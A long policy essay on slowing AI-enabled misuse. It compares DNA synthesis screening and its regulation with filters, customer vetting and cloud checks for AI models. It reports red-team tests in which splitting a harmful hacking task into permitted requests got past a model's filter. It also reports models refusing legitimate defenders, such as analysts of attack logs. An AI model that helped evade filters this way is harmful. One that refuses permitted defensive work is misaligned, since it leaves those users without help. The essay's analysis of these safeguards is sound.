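Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI will change the economy slowly. After a model gains an ability, companies still have to build products around it, people have to change how they work, and regulators have to approve some uses. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they are answering, agrees with this part of their case. He points out that economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and even some occupations that looked vulnerable to automation have gained jobs and higher wages.

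The two say this argument doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They base their optimism about attacks on a separate claim, that society can make itself more resilient. Their work on jobs is therefore not evidence that AI-assisted attacks will also arrive slowly.

Kapoor and Narayanan's point about adoption counts somewhat against their hopes for resilience. The schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that they name as having weak defences all have to buy products, change how people work and follow regulations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who says that a ransomware crew changes its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation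 between many agencies, and that the US federal government isn't known for being good at these.

Even well-run organisations can be too slow to protect their users from attacks built with AI. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already found and repaired the flaws, but the published fixes showed where the flaws were, and the attacks would have worked until users received the repaired version.

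### Toner's adaptation buffer

Most of the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare, comes from the lag between the most advanced models and their open equivalents. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay wide availability by a limited amount. She thinks it is valuable that companies currently keep their most advanced models private and that open equivalents appear only months or years later, and she is happy to call this nonproliferation if others do. The other is to get better at forecasting which dangerous abilities are about to appear, which doesn't slow their spread but lets people start preparing before a model has them.

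Her own example shows how uncertain a forecast can be. She thought the buffer had already begun because AI was close enough to helping novices make known pathogens. She cited a February 2025 document in which OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. If the buffer began then and lasted four to eight months, it ended between June and October 2025. But in the laboratory trial that summer, the best closed models gave beginners no clear advantage, so the warning may well have come early, which wastes some money but is a much smaller mistake than warning too late.

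Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. If someone discovered a technique that made models already in circulation much better at hacking, there would be no buffer, because everyone would already have the weights. Securing critical infrastructure might also prove extremely hard. She says she doesn't much like our chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

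### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Toner's first method assumes that withholding an AI model delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Commey uses a mathematical model to work out when that is true. It has three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunists who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders. If a company withholds an AI model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute. They might steal or distil a model, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a foreign release.

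Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in any given week stays the same for as long as it keeps looking. If the rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt)

The paper's illustrative rates of getting a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months. If the company withheld the model for a year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute by the end. If it published the model at the start, all of them would have the capability. Publishing therefore raises the chance of having the capability after a year by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

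The paper's main result is that withholding a capability equally useful to attackers and defenders holds defenders back more if sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster. A foreign intelligence service can perhaps steal a model's weights, but small hospitals and volunteer programmers can't.

In July 2026, Hugging Face staff asked commercial models to help work out what OpenAI's agents had done, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own computers. The case shows that a rule meant for attackers can stop a victim in the middle of an attack. Commey doesn't claim that it shows how often safeguards get in defenders' way, and nobody ran a matched test.

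The result doesn't prove that companies should publish their models. Opportunists have few other ways to get the capability, so they would gain almost all of it from publication. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries, so publishing it still helps them more than it helps defenders.

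Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model on the company's servers, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none. Each does best under some assumptions. Keeping the model on the company's servers does best when opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. It did best in 18% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested, but this share ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely Commey let the assumptions vary. Commey chose the input numbers for illustration and says nobody has yet measured how long opportunistic misusers or sophisticated adversaries take to find a substitute.

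The model is most useful for showing what someone who favours withholding an AI system has to establish. The case for withholding is probably stronger for biology than for hacking. Few people who defend against a pandemic need a system that can help make a virus, since they mostly need vaccines, masks and clean air. But network defenders often need the same skills as attackers, so withholding a system from everyone is a real loss to them.

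### Four months against three years

Suppose a frontier model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January, and open models match it four months later. The government decides on the first day to require a physical safeguard, such as a device in every benchtop synthesizer that checks what the machine is making. If the government takes 18 months to write the rule, and manufacturers and laboratories take another 18 to comply, the safeguard will be in place after three years. The ability will have been publicly available for 32 of those 36 months.

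Three years is an assumption, but hardly a pessimistic one. The US government first published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, eight years after scientists reported synthesising poliovirus, and it was voluntary. COVID-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, yet Britain authorised the first fully tested one in December 2020, almost eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence, and most of the world's people had to wait until well into the next year or longer for a dose.

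The table shows how long an ability would be available before each safeguard was ready, if work on the safeguard began the day the ability first appeared. The one-month figure for a software patch is also an assumption.

| Safeguard | Time to prepare | Exposed if the lag is 4 months | Exposed if the lag is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 1 month | None | None |
| Vaccine at COVID-19 speed, to first authorisation | 11 months | 7 months | 3 months |
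| Physical rule | 36 months | 32 months | 28 months |

Doubling the lag cuts the exposure by more than half for the vaccine but by only an eighth for the physical rule. Starting work on the rule two years before the ability appears would cut the exposure from 32 months to 8. Forecasting is therefore the more useful of Toner's two methods for slow safeguards, while a modest delay in release helps most with safeguards that are almost ready in time. A government that waits for proof that a model is dangerous before starting a three-year project loses most of the buffer's potential benefit.

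Commey's model allows for the possibility that an adversary finds a substitute before open models catch up. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish a safeguard, λ the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries find one and before the window closes is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

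With Commey's illustrative rates, defenders take about five months on average, and a four-month window gives them a 50% chance of finishing before adversaries have the capability. If defenders take three years on average, the chance falls to 9%. Even if nobody ever published the model, those slower defenders would have a 26% chance, because adversaries would usually find a substitute first. These figures overstate the chances of slow projects, because the formula gives a three-year project some chance of finishing in its first month, and no factory is built or law passed that quickly.

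The table shows exposure, but the danger also depends on what skills people need to use the model. A biological attack still requires laboratory skill, so the number of people who could use the model for one may grow slowly during the 32 months. No engineered pandemic occurred in the eight years between the synthetic poliovirus and the American guidance, probably in part because laboratory skill spread slowly. A government that took eight years to respond to an AI hacking ability would not have that delay to protect it, because people could start using the ability the day they downloaded the model.

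## Did biosecurity really move from access control to screening and defence?

Governments never gave up the older controls on dangerous pathogens, and in July 2026 the United States tightened some of them. Screening DNA orders is also a form of access control, because it is meant to keep certain sequences from people who have no good reason to hold them. Spending on defence grew quickly after the anthrax letters of 2001, long before the US government tried to make screening compulsory. Biosecurity added new measures to the old ones, so it is a poor example of access control being replaced.

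### The controls that came first

Until 2002, keeping dangerous viruses out of the wrong hands mostly meant guarding samples of them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American rules. The Department of Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services keep a list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins they consider a severe threat. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer one needs government authorisation. Export rules restrict sending many dangerous organisms abroad, and federal guidelines call for research institutions to set up committees that review the safety of work with altered genes.

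Some of these rules already applied to DNA. The genomes of certain viruses themselves count as select agents, though in 2006 the list included only those that scientists could most readily turn into a virus. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a felony.

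### Voluntary checks

Scientists showed in 1981 that a DNA copy of the poliovirus genome could make cells produce the virus, but they started with real poliovirus. The New York team that made poliovirus in 2002 needed only the published sequence and short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. Eckard Wimmer, a member of the team, told the *New York Times* that the work was meant as a warning. Restricting access to stored samples of a virus is less useful if people can make the virus themselves.

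DNA suppliers began checking orders before any government asked them to. After the 2001 attacks, Blue Heron tested software that compared its orders with the sequences of select agents. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that every supplier screen orders too, and that governments license the machines and chemicals as well. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* invented a company and had 78 letters of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The whole genome has about 185,000 letters, so the piece was harmless, but the story showed that many suppliers weren't checking.

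Later that year a federal advisory board recommended common standards for screening, and said that federally funded scientists should have to buy from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because it was easier to update than a law and didn't need a regulator. Eighteen years after the board's recommendation, the government announced a similar funding condition.

The suppliers meanwhile argued about how much checking they could afford. In 2009 a group of German companies wanted human experts to examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences, which would be faster and cheaper but miss more threats. Critics objected, and the two manufacturers dropped the idea within months. They then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with three other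 companies, and its members agreed to have a person review every worrying match.

HHS's voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* followed in 2010. It left out oligos, which are short single strands, because they are harder to turn into a pathogen and would have been harder to screen. According to Epstein and colleagues, a 2015 report found that most companies followed the guidance.

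### What happens to an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene of 1,000 bases for an enzyme that many bacteria use to digest sugar. The supplier's software first compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with general collections of known DNA. It also works out which proteins the DNA could produce, because different DNA sequences can code for the same protein. Cells read DNA three bases at a time and can start at any of three positions on either strand, so the software has to check six possible translations.

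The supplier also checks the customer. The laboratory gives its institution, address, country and contact details, and the supplier checks the customer's name against government lists of people and organisations it may not sell to.

In this case the closest match to the gene comes from a regulated bacterium, so the software flags the order. An expert then reviews it and sees that the enzyme has nothing to do with disease. Under the IGSC's rules, the expert can accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or refuse it. The expert may ask what the gene is for and confirm with the university that the laboratory exists. Under the 2010 guidance, the supplier should contact the FBI if serious doubts remain. Here the answers make sense, so the supplier ships the DNA. It keeps a record of the order and the checks for eight years, which is how long American prosecutors have to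 bring a case for illegal possession of a biological agent.

Human review has become relatively more expensive as DNA has become cheaper. If an expert costs $60 an hour and spends half an hour on an order, the review costs $30. That would have been 3% of the price of a gene that cost about $1,000 in 2006. At the prices suppliers now advertise for a gene of the same length, it is between 20% and 43%. Most orders never reach a human reviewer, but the cost of reviewing those that do is why suppliers want fewer false alarms and why a company that skips the checks can undercut one that doesn't.

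Screening that compares orders with known threats also needs constant updating. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes 2025 research in which some AI-redesigned sequences escaped screening software in computer tests, and reports that screening companies issued fixes before the results were published.

### From advice to a condition of funding

The US government gave screening little attention for most of the 2010s. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and eighteen since 2022. Many of the eighteen are non-binding bills, reports and letters.

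The first attempt at a binding rule was a White House framework of April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone with federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), and that length was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, and for the next year and a half it was unclear what would follow.

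The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026. The fullest account is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Like the 2024 framework, NSTM-6 applies to people and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution. They may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.

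To be certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get bad orders past them. Until now, suppliers have mostly vouched for their own screening.

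NSTM-6 also applies to benchtop synthesizers. New machines must reject any job that a verified screener hasn't approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. This restores some of the supplier's role as a chokepoint, because each sequence needs approval. But the rule doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines.

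A university that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements about compliance can also lead to a case under the law against defrauding the government.

The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. There are already reasons to doubt how well they will work. NIST's duties depend on money it may not get, and a later president can change the policy without asking Congress. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but complained, as 王 reports, that some of the wording is vague and that strands shorter than 50 nucleotides are not checked.

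The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier with both publicly and privately funded customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. But a supplier that sells only to private customers gains little from paying for screening, and anyone who wants to avoid being screened can buy from it.

Even a perfect check on orders would miss the ready-made DNA that scientists often get from non-profit repositories or from one another. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* notes that screening guidance hasn't traditionally applied to products from repositories. Most of the specialists consulted for that work wanted repositories to check customers too, at least for the most dangerous viruses.

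### The old controls got stricter

In the United States, access controls have become stricter in several ways, which suggests that screening has not replaced them. A policy dated 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Broadly, this means experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, with serious consequences for society. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, institutions with federal funding must now assess all their life sciences research for these risks, including work that nobody had thought dangerous. The policy also prohibits some collaborations with countries, institutions and people that the government considers a concern.

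Earlier policies of this kind relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The new policy can apply to any biological agent if the likely result of the research is bad enough. That makes it harder to get around but leaves more to each institution's judgement. The select agent rules and export controls still exist.

Defence has a long history as well. The anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five, and by Hindustan Times' count doctors put 32,000 people on preventive antibiotics. Soon afterwards, in 2003, the United States began placing air samplers in large cities to detect attacks with germs such as anthrax. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks, and the national stockpile later held enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Political support for defence hasn't been steady. In August 2025 HHS began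 winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, responded to NSTM-6 by calling screening one tool among many and asking for more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) compares these safeguards to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each has holes, but someone who gets through one slice may be stopped by the next. If three safeguards each missed three attempts in ten, and their failures were unrelated, 0.3³, or 2.7%, of attempts would get past all of them. But failures are often related, because an attacker can look for the holes. If an attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen, only two safeguards remain, and the chance of getting past both is 9%.

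Screening of DNA orders has always been backed up by other safeguards. A person with a suspicious sequence still needs a laboratory and may attract the attention of colleagues or the police, and a country that fails to stop an attack may still have vaccines. Whether screening is a good model for another technology therefore depends on which of these safeguards that technology would also have.

### Should every buyer be covered?

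In June 2026 a large group of scientists, security experts and executives published an open letter calling on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory for nucleic acid synthesis. FAI, which helped organise the letter, lists the signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. GEN's *Open Letter* presents the letter as a rare point of agreement across science and technology.

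The AI companies' support is easy to understand, since the checks would fall on somebody else's product. The DNA suppliers' wish to be regulated is more surprising. Gammack explains it in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. His company, a DNA supplier, pays for screening, waits while staff investigate orders and sometimes turns customers away, so it may lose sales to a competitor that does none of this. One careless supplier can also undo everyone else's work, so he wants the same rules for all of them.

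His argument is persuasive, but suppliers also have a more self-interested reason to want regulation. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a strict rule could protect the large ones from new competitors. They suggest that public standards and a competitive market in screening services would help small suppliers, and some screening software is already free.

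Two bills would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, back the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Cotton introduced in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill covers every supplier selling to American customers and provides for audits and test attacks. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows that the second bill reached a House committee on 31 August.

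NTI's specialists want Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. They would give Commerce a year to write binding rules and have it review them every two years. Mehta and Hopkins are less confident that anything will pass, because Congress now enacts very few laws and even bipartisan bills get stuck.

Rob Carlson, who collected the DNA prices discussed earlier, has long objected to restricting biotechnology. He argues that restrictions create perverse incentives and can leave everyone less secure. If lawful purchases become slow or intrusive, some customers will look for a supplier that asks no questions, or will make the DNA themselves. The restrictions then mostly burden honest researchers, and the authorities can no longer track the people they most wanted to watch.

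The objection is strongest against bans and licences, and weaker against a check that nearly every customer passes within a day or so. The main evidence against it is that in the decade after 2010, most American suppliers screened orders and their customers mostly kept buying from them. Supporters of screening have also taken inconvenience seriously. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, includes cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among its goals for 2030.

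Carlson's worry fits benchtop synthesizers better. NSTM-6 requires permission for new machines to operate but exempts old ones, so an old machine becomes more attractive to anyone who wants privacy, whether to protect a trade secret or to hide a crime. A compulsory buy-back would remove that incentive but would cost money and annoy laboratories that have done nothing wrong. The evidence seems to me to support covering every buyer, though the case would be stronger if the rule also dealt with old machines.

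### Suppliers outside the United States

An American rule covers only part of the market. Zakaria and colleagues cite a survey of more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide, of which only 69, about one in ten, had screening that an outsider could identify. The Sentinel Bio authors' target is more than 80% by 2030. The survey probably understates how much of the market is screened, because it counts small and large companies equally and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries also reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

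China is the largest market without national guidance on screening, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the IGSC and say they screen their orders. North America buys roughly 40% to 55% of the world's synthetic DNA, and the rest of the world, including China, buys the remainder. These shares don't measure how much DNA Chinese companies make or how carefully they screen it.

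The US government still has some influence over foreign suppliers because American buyers purchase 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A foreign company that wants those customers would have to follow American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. This estimate assumes that foreign suppliers would screen all their customers, not just the American ones.

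The European Union is considering a law that would require screening by every company selling or making synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has published voluntary guidance, and a New Zealand bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms. If all the large markets eventually require screening, suppliers elsewhere will have a strong commercial reason to screen too, but a buyer who wants to avoid checks needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

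### Why few attacks prove little

Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with a pathogen made from synthetic DNA. This doesn't show that the safeguards work, because a rare event can go a long time without happening even if nothing is done to prevent it.

Suppose that, without screening, such an attack would happen once every 50 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the 24 years from 2002 to 2026 would be e^(−24/50), or about 62%. If screening prevented half of the attacks, the chance would be e^(−24/100), or about 79%. An absence of attacks is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if screening halves the risk as if it does nothing. Someone who thought in 2002 that these two possibilities were equally likely should now put the chance that screening halves the risk at about 56%.

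The record has other explanations too. Few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who do may lack the laboratory skills or get a pathogen from another source. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who died before any trial. He had authorised access to anthrax, so a check on DNA orders would have made no difference.

Direct tests are more informative, and their results are worrying. Zakaria and colleagues describe one in which researchers posing as an organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genome from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six shipped them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. If screening was that easy to pass, it probably wasn't the main reason for the lack of attacks.

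The case for crediting police and border controls isn't much stronger. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that the US has intercepted dangerous biological material more by luck than by design, citing unlicensed laboratories that officials found by accident. Known interceptions also can't show how many shipments got through.

NSTM-6 could produce better evidence. NIST's test orders will measure how often suppliers miss a dangerous sequence, and the reports that screeners send to the FBI should show whether any flagged customers had bad intentions. Neither will count the people who didn't place an order because they expected it to be screened.

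## Can screening work for AI as it does for DNA orders?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can screen users' requests much as a DNA supplier screens orders, and both OpenAI and Anthropic do this. But it is harder to tell from a request than from a DNA sequence whether the customer could do harm with it. Screening can keep the newest abilities from a refused user at first, but that user can often download a model of similar ability some months later. Checks by cloud companies and controls inside chips work mainly against very large users. Users can usually remove the safeguards trained into an open model.

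### What DNA screening depends on

Screening a DNA order is useful to the extent that five things are true:

1. Most orders go through a few suppliers.
2. The supplier sees the whole item.
3. An expert can judge the danger by looking at the item.
4. Customers can wait for the check.
5. A refused customer can't easily get the item elsewhere.

Only the fourth is comfortably true of DNA today. An order takes days to arrive anyway, so half an hour of expert review makes little difference. But there are hundreds of suppliers, and 王 reports Kevin Esvelt's warning that a terrorist could split an order among several of them. Judging the danger is also getting harder. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, complained in October that suppliers would soon have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list.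 The government had promised guidance on how to do this but hadn't issued it. NSTM-6 replaced that standard a month later and left the problem to NIST.

So AI screening doesn't have to be perfect to match DNA screening. There are four places where someone could try it.

| Where the check happens | What the checker can see | What a refused user can try next |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Requests and answers | Another provider, or an open model |
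| Cloud computing company | Who is renting, how many chips, and for how long | Another cloud company, or their own chips |
| Chip | Roughly where it is and how much it computes | An older chip |
| Open-weight model | Nothing after the release | Training the safeguard away |

### One model under two names

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products: Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is only for vetted people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have identical weights but different filters around them.

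The filter for hacking has two stages. A simple detector, called a probe, monitors the model's internal calculations on all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. Another AI model then examines the flagged conversations and decides whether to block them, partly based on the probe's result. On most of Anthropic's services, a blocked request goes to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer.

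The filter blocks considerable hacking ability. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts in a test based on known Firefox flaws, though the test left out some of the browser's protections. Because the filter triggered consistently on all of its hacking tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. But the requests in those tests were openly about hacking, and a real attacker would disguise theirs.

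Anthropic has to rely on rough signs to judge how dangerous a request is. For example, Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in a program's source code, which programmers write and read, but not in the compiled version that computers run. This is a reasonable way to separate defenders from attackers, because defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. But it keeps a hospital from using the model to check software it bought in compiled form, and it doesn't stop an attacker from using the model to study open-source programs.

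The fact that matters most is often missing from the request. Testing a company's network for weaknesses is legal if the company has agreed to it and usually a crime otherwise, even though the commands may be the same. OpenAI allows its vetted users to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, but it can't confirm the permission by reading the request. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

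### Checking the customer instead

When a request reveals too little, a provider can check who is making it. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company planned a broad release but reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, most of which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI said access through Daybreak Blue would follow.

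OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders has two levels. Blue gives approved users the general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Red gives them models trained specifically for hacking. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* describes identity checks on applicants, legal statements about how they will use the models, and continued monitoring. A DNA supplier also checks its customers, but it can't watch what they do with the DNA afterwards.

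The two levels were very different. In an OpenAI test of advanced hacking requests, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2% for Blue users, so a defender gained almost nothing on these tasks by passing the checks for Blue. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed.

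In biology, too, legitimate and harmful work can require the same knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anyone who makes a live vaccine also has to grow the pathogen it protects against. An expert at a DNA supplier can clear an order after seeing that it is for a harmless enzyme, but a vaccine developer and a terrorist might ask an AI model the same question in the same words.

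Anthropic first launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Patients and students benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and designing molecules still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their research. In September Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* a verification programme for these scientists, developed with the US government. At that point Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. A DNA supplier can serve a new university laboratory almost anywhere within days, so for now honest foreign scientists can get synthetic DNA much more easily than they can use the best models.

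### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Most large tasks, good or bad, consist mainly of ordinary steps. A user can ask about each step separately, without saying what it is for, and combine the answers later. If the user spreads the questions over several conversations or companies, no provider sees the whole task.

Anthropic hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's filter, and their results suggest that it is weak against harmful tasks split into permitted requests. Direct attacks mostly failed. An automated attacker built by the company Gray Swan tried 200 questions, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses, and got useful information on only two. Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws. The filter blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, however, the testers divided the work into requests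 that Anthropic's rules allow. Four of the ten produced a working attack, but only with help from a second, less capable model.

Anthropic plays these results down, saying that the methods took a lot of manual work, applied only to the tasks in question, and relied on the weaker model for the most dangerous steps. It expects weaker models could have done about as well alone. That is plausible for flaws as well known as these. Its response would be less reassuring if the difficult part of a task also looked harmless.

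DNA screening handles a split order somewhat better than AI screening handles a split request. If a piece of DNA is long enough, software can still match it to the dangerous genome it came from, because that genome is in a database. Nobody can compile a similar database of innocent questions that might add up to an attack. NTI's specialists also describe reports of flagged orders, which might let the FBI connect orders placed with different suppliers.

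AI providers can look for patterns in their own records only if they have kept them. In June Anthropic started requiring that all traffic on its most capable models be stored for 30 days. SecurityBrief Asia reports that one purpose was to detect behaviour spread across several requests. The period is far shorter than the eight years required of American DNA suppliers, but the rule was still unpopular with customers. A bank or hospital, for example, may understandably not want another company to hold its conversations. Anthropic is introducing a system in which businesses store the records on cloud systems they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until it is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable 5.1 with no retention at all, so Anthropic can't search their past conversations for patterns.

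### One malicious request in a million

Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when almost all users are honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives one million requests, of which exactly one is malicious. The filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The number of false alarms is

999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000,

so the chance that any particular flagged request is the malicious one is only about 1 in 10,500. If a person spent five minutes on each flagged request, the job would take 833 hours and cost $50,000 at $60 an hour.

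A DNA supplier that fills 10,000 orders a year and also flags 1% of them would have 100 orders for its experts to review. (The real rate doesn't seem to be public.) At half an hour each, the reviews would take 50 hours and cost $3,000. One employee could do them alongside other work.

Whether a supplier can afford to review orders depends on the price of the product as well as the number of orders. For a DNA supplier, a review costs less than half the price of a 1,000-base gene. Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token answer brings in 5 cents. A five-minute review of that answer at $60 an hour costs $5, a hundred times as much.

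A million requests is also a small number for a large AI company. In July 2025 OpenAI said that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or a million every 35 seconds. If screening software wrongly flagged 1% of them and a person spent five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 260,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. AI companies therefore have to let software make nearly all the screening decisions.

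A second filter can help a lot. If it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, only about 100 false alarms remain, which one person can review in a day. The mistakes are probably related, though. For example, both filters may flag a nurse's question about a toxin for the same reason.

The provider could also judge accounts instead of single requests. If false alarms happened at random, only one or two innocent users in a million would trigger the filter five or more times in twenty requests. But a security researcher may trigger it all day. This is a good argument for verification programmes, which take the honest people who look most suspicious out of the general pool. The filter can then be stricter with everyone else and raise fewer false alarms than it otherwise would.

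Until that happens, much of the harm from false alarms falls on defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them have been getting frequent refusals from the leading models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's new cybersecurity filter blocks 60% fewer harmless requests than the old one. In the invented example, that would reduce 10,000 false alarms to 4,000, which would help users a lot but still leave far too many for people to review.

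### Checking who rents the computers

Someone who doesn't want a provider to see their requests can download an open model and rent chips to run it. Cloud companies could check these customers as banks check people who open accounts. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers train certain large AI models.

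Cloud computing does well on the first condition, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of it worldwide, but badly on the second and third. A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but it normally doesn't look at what the chips are computing. Many customers would leave if it did, and some chips can encrypt their work so that the cloud company can't read it.

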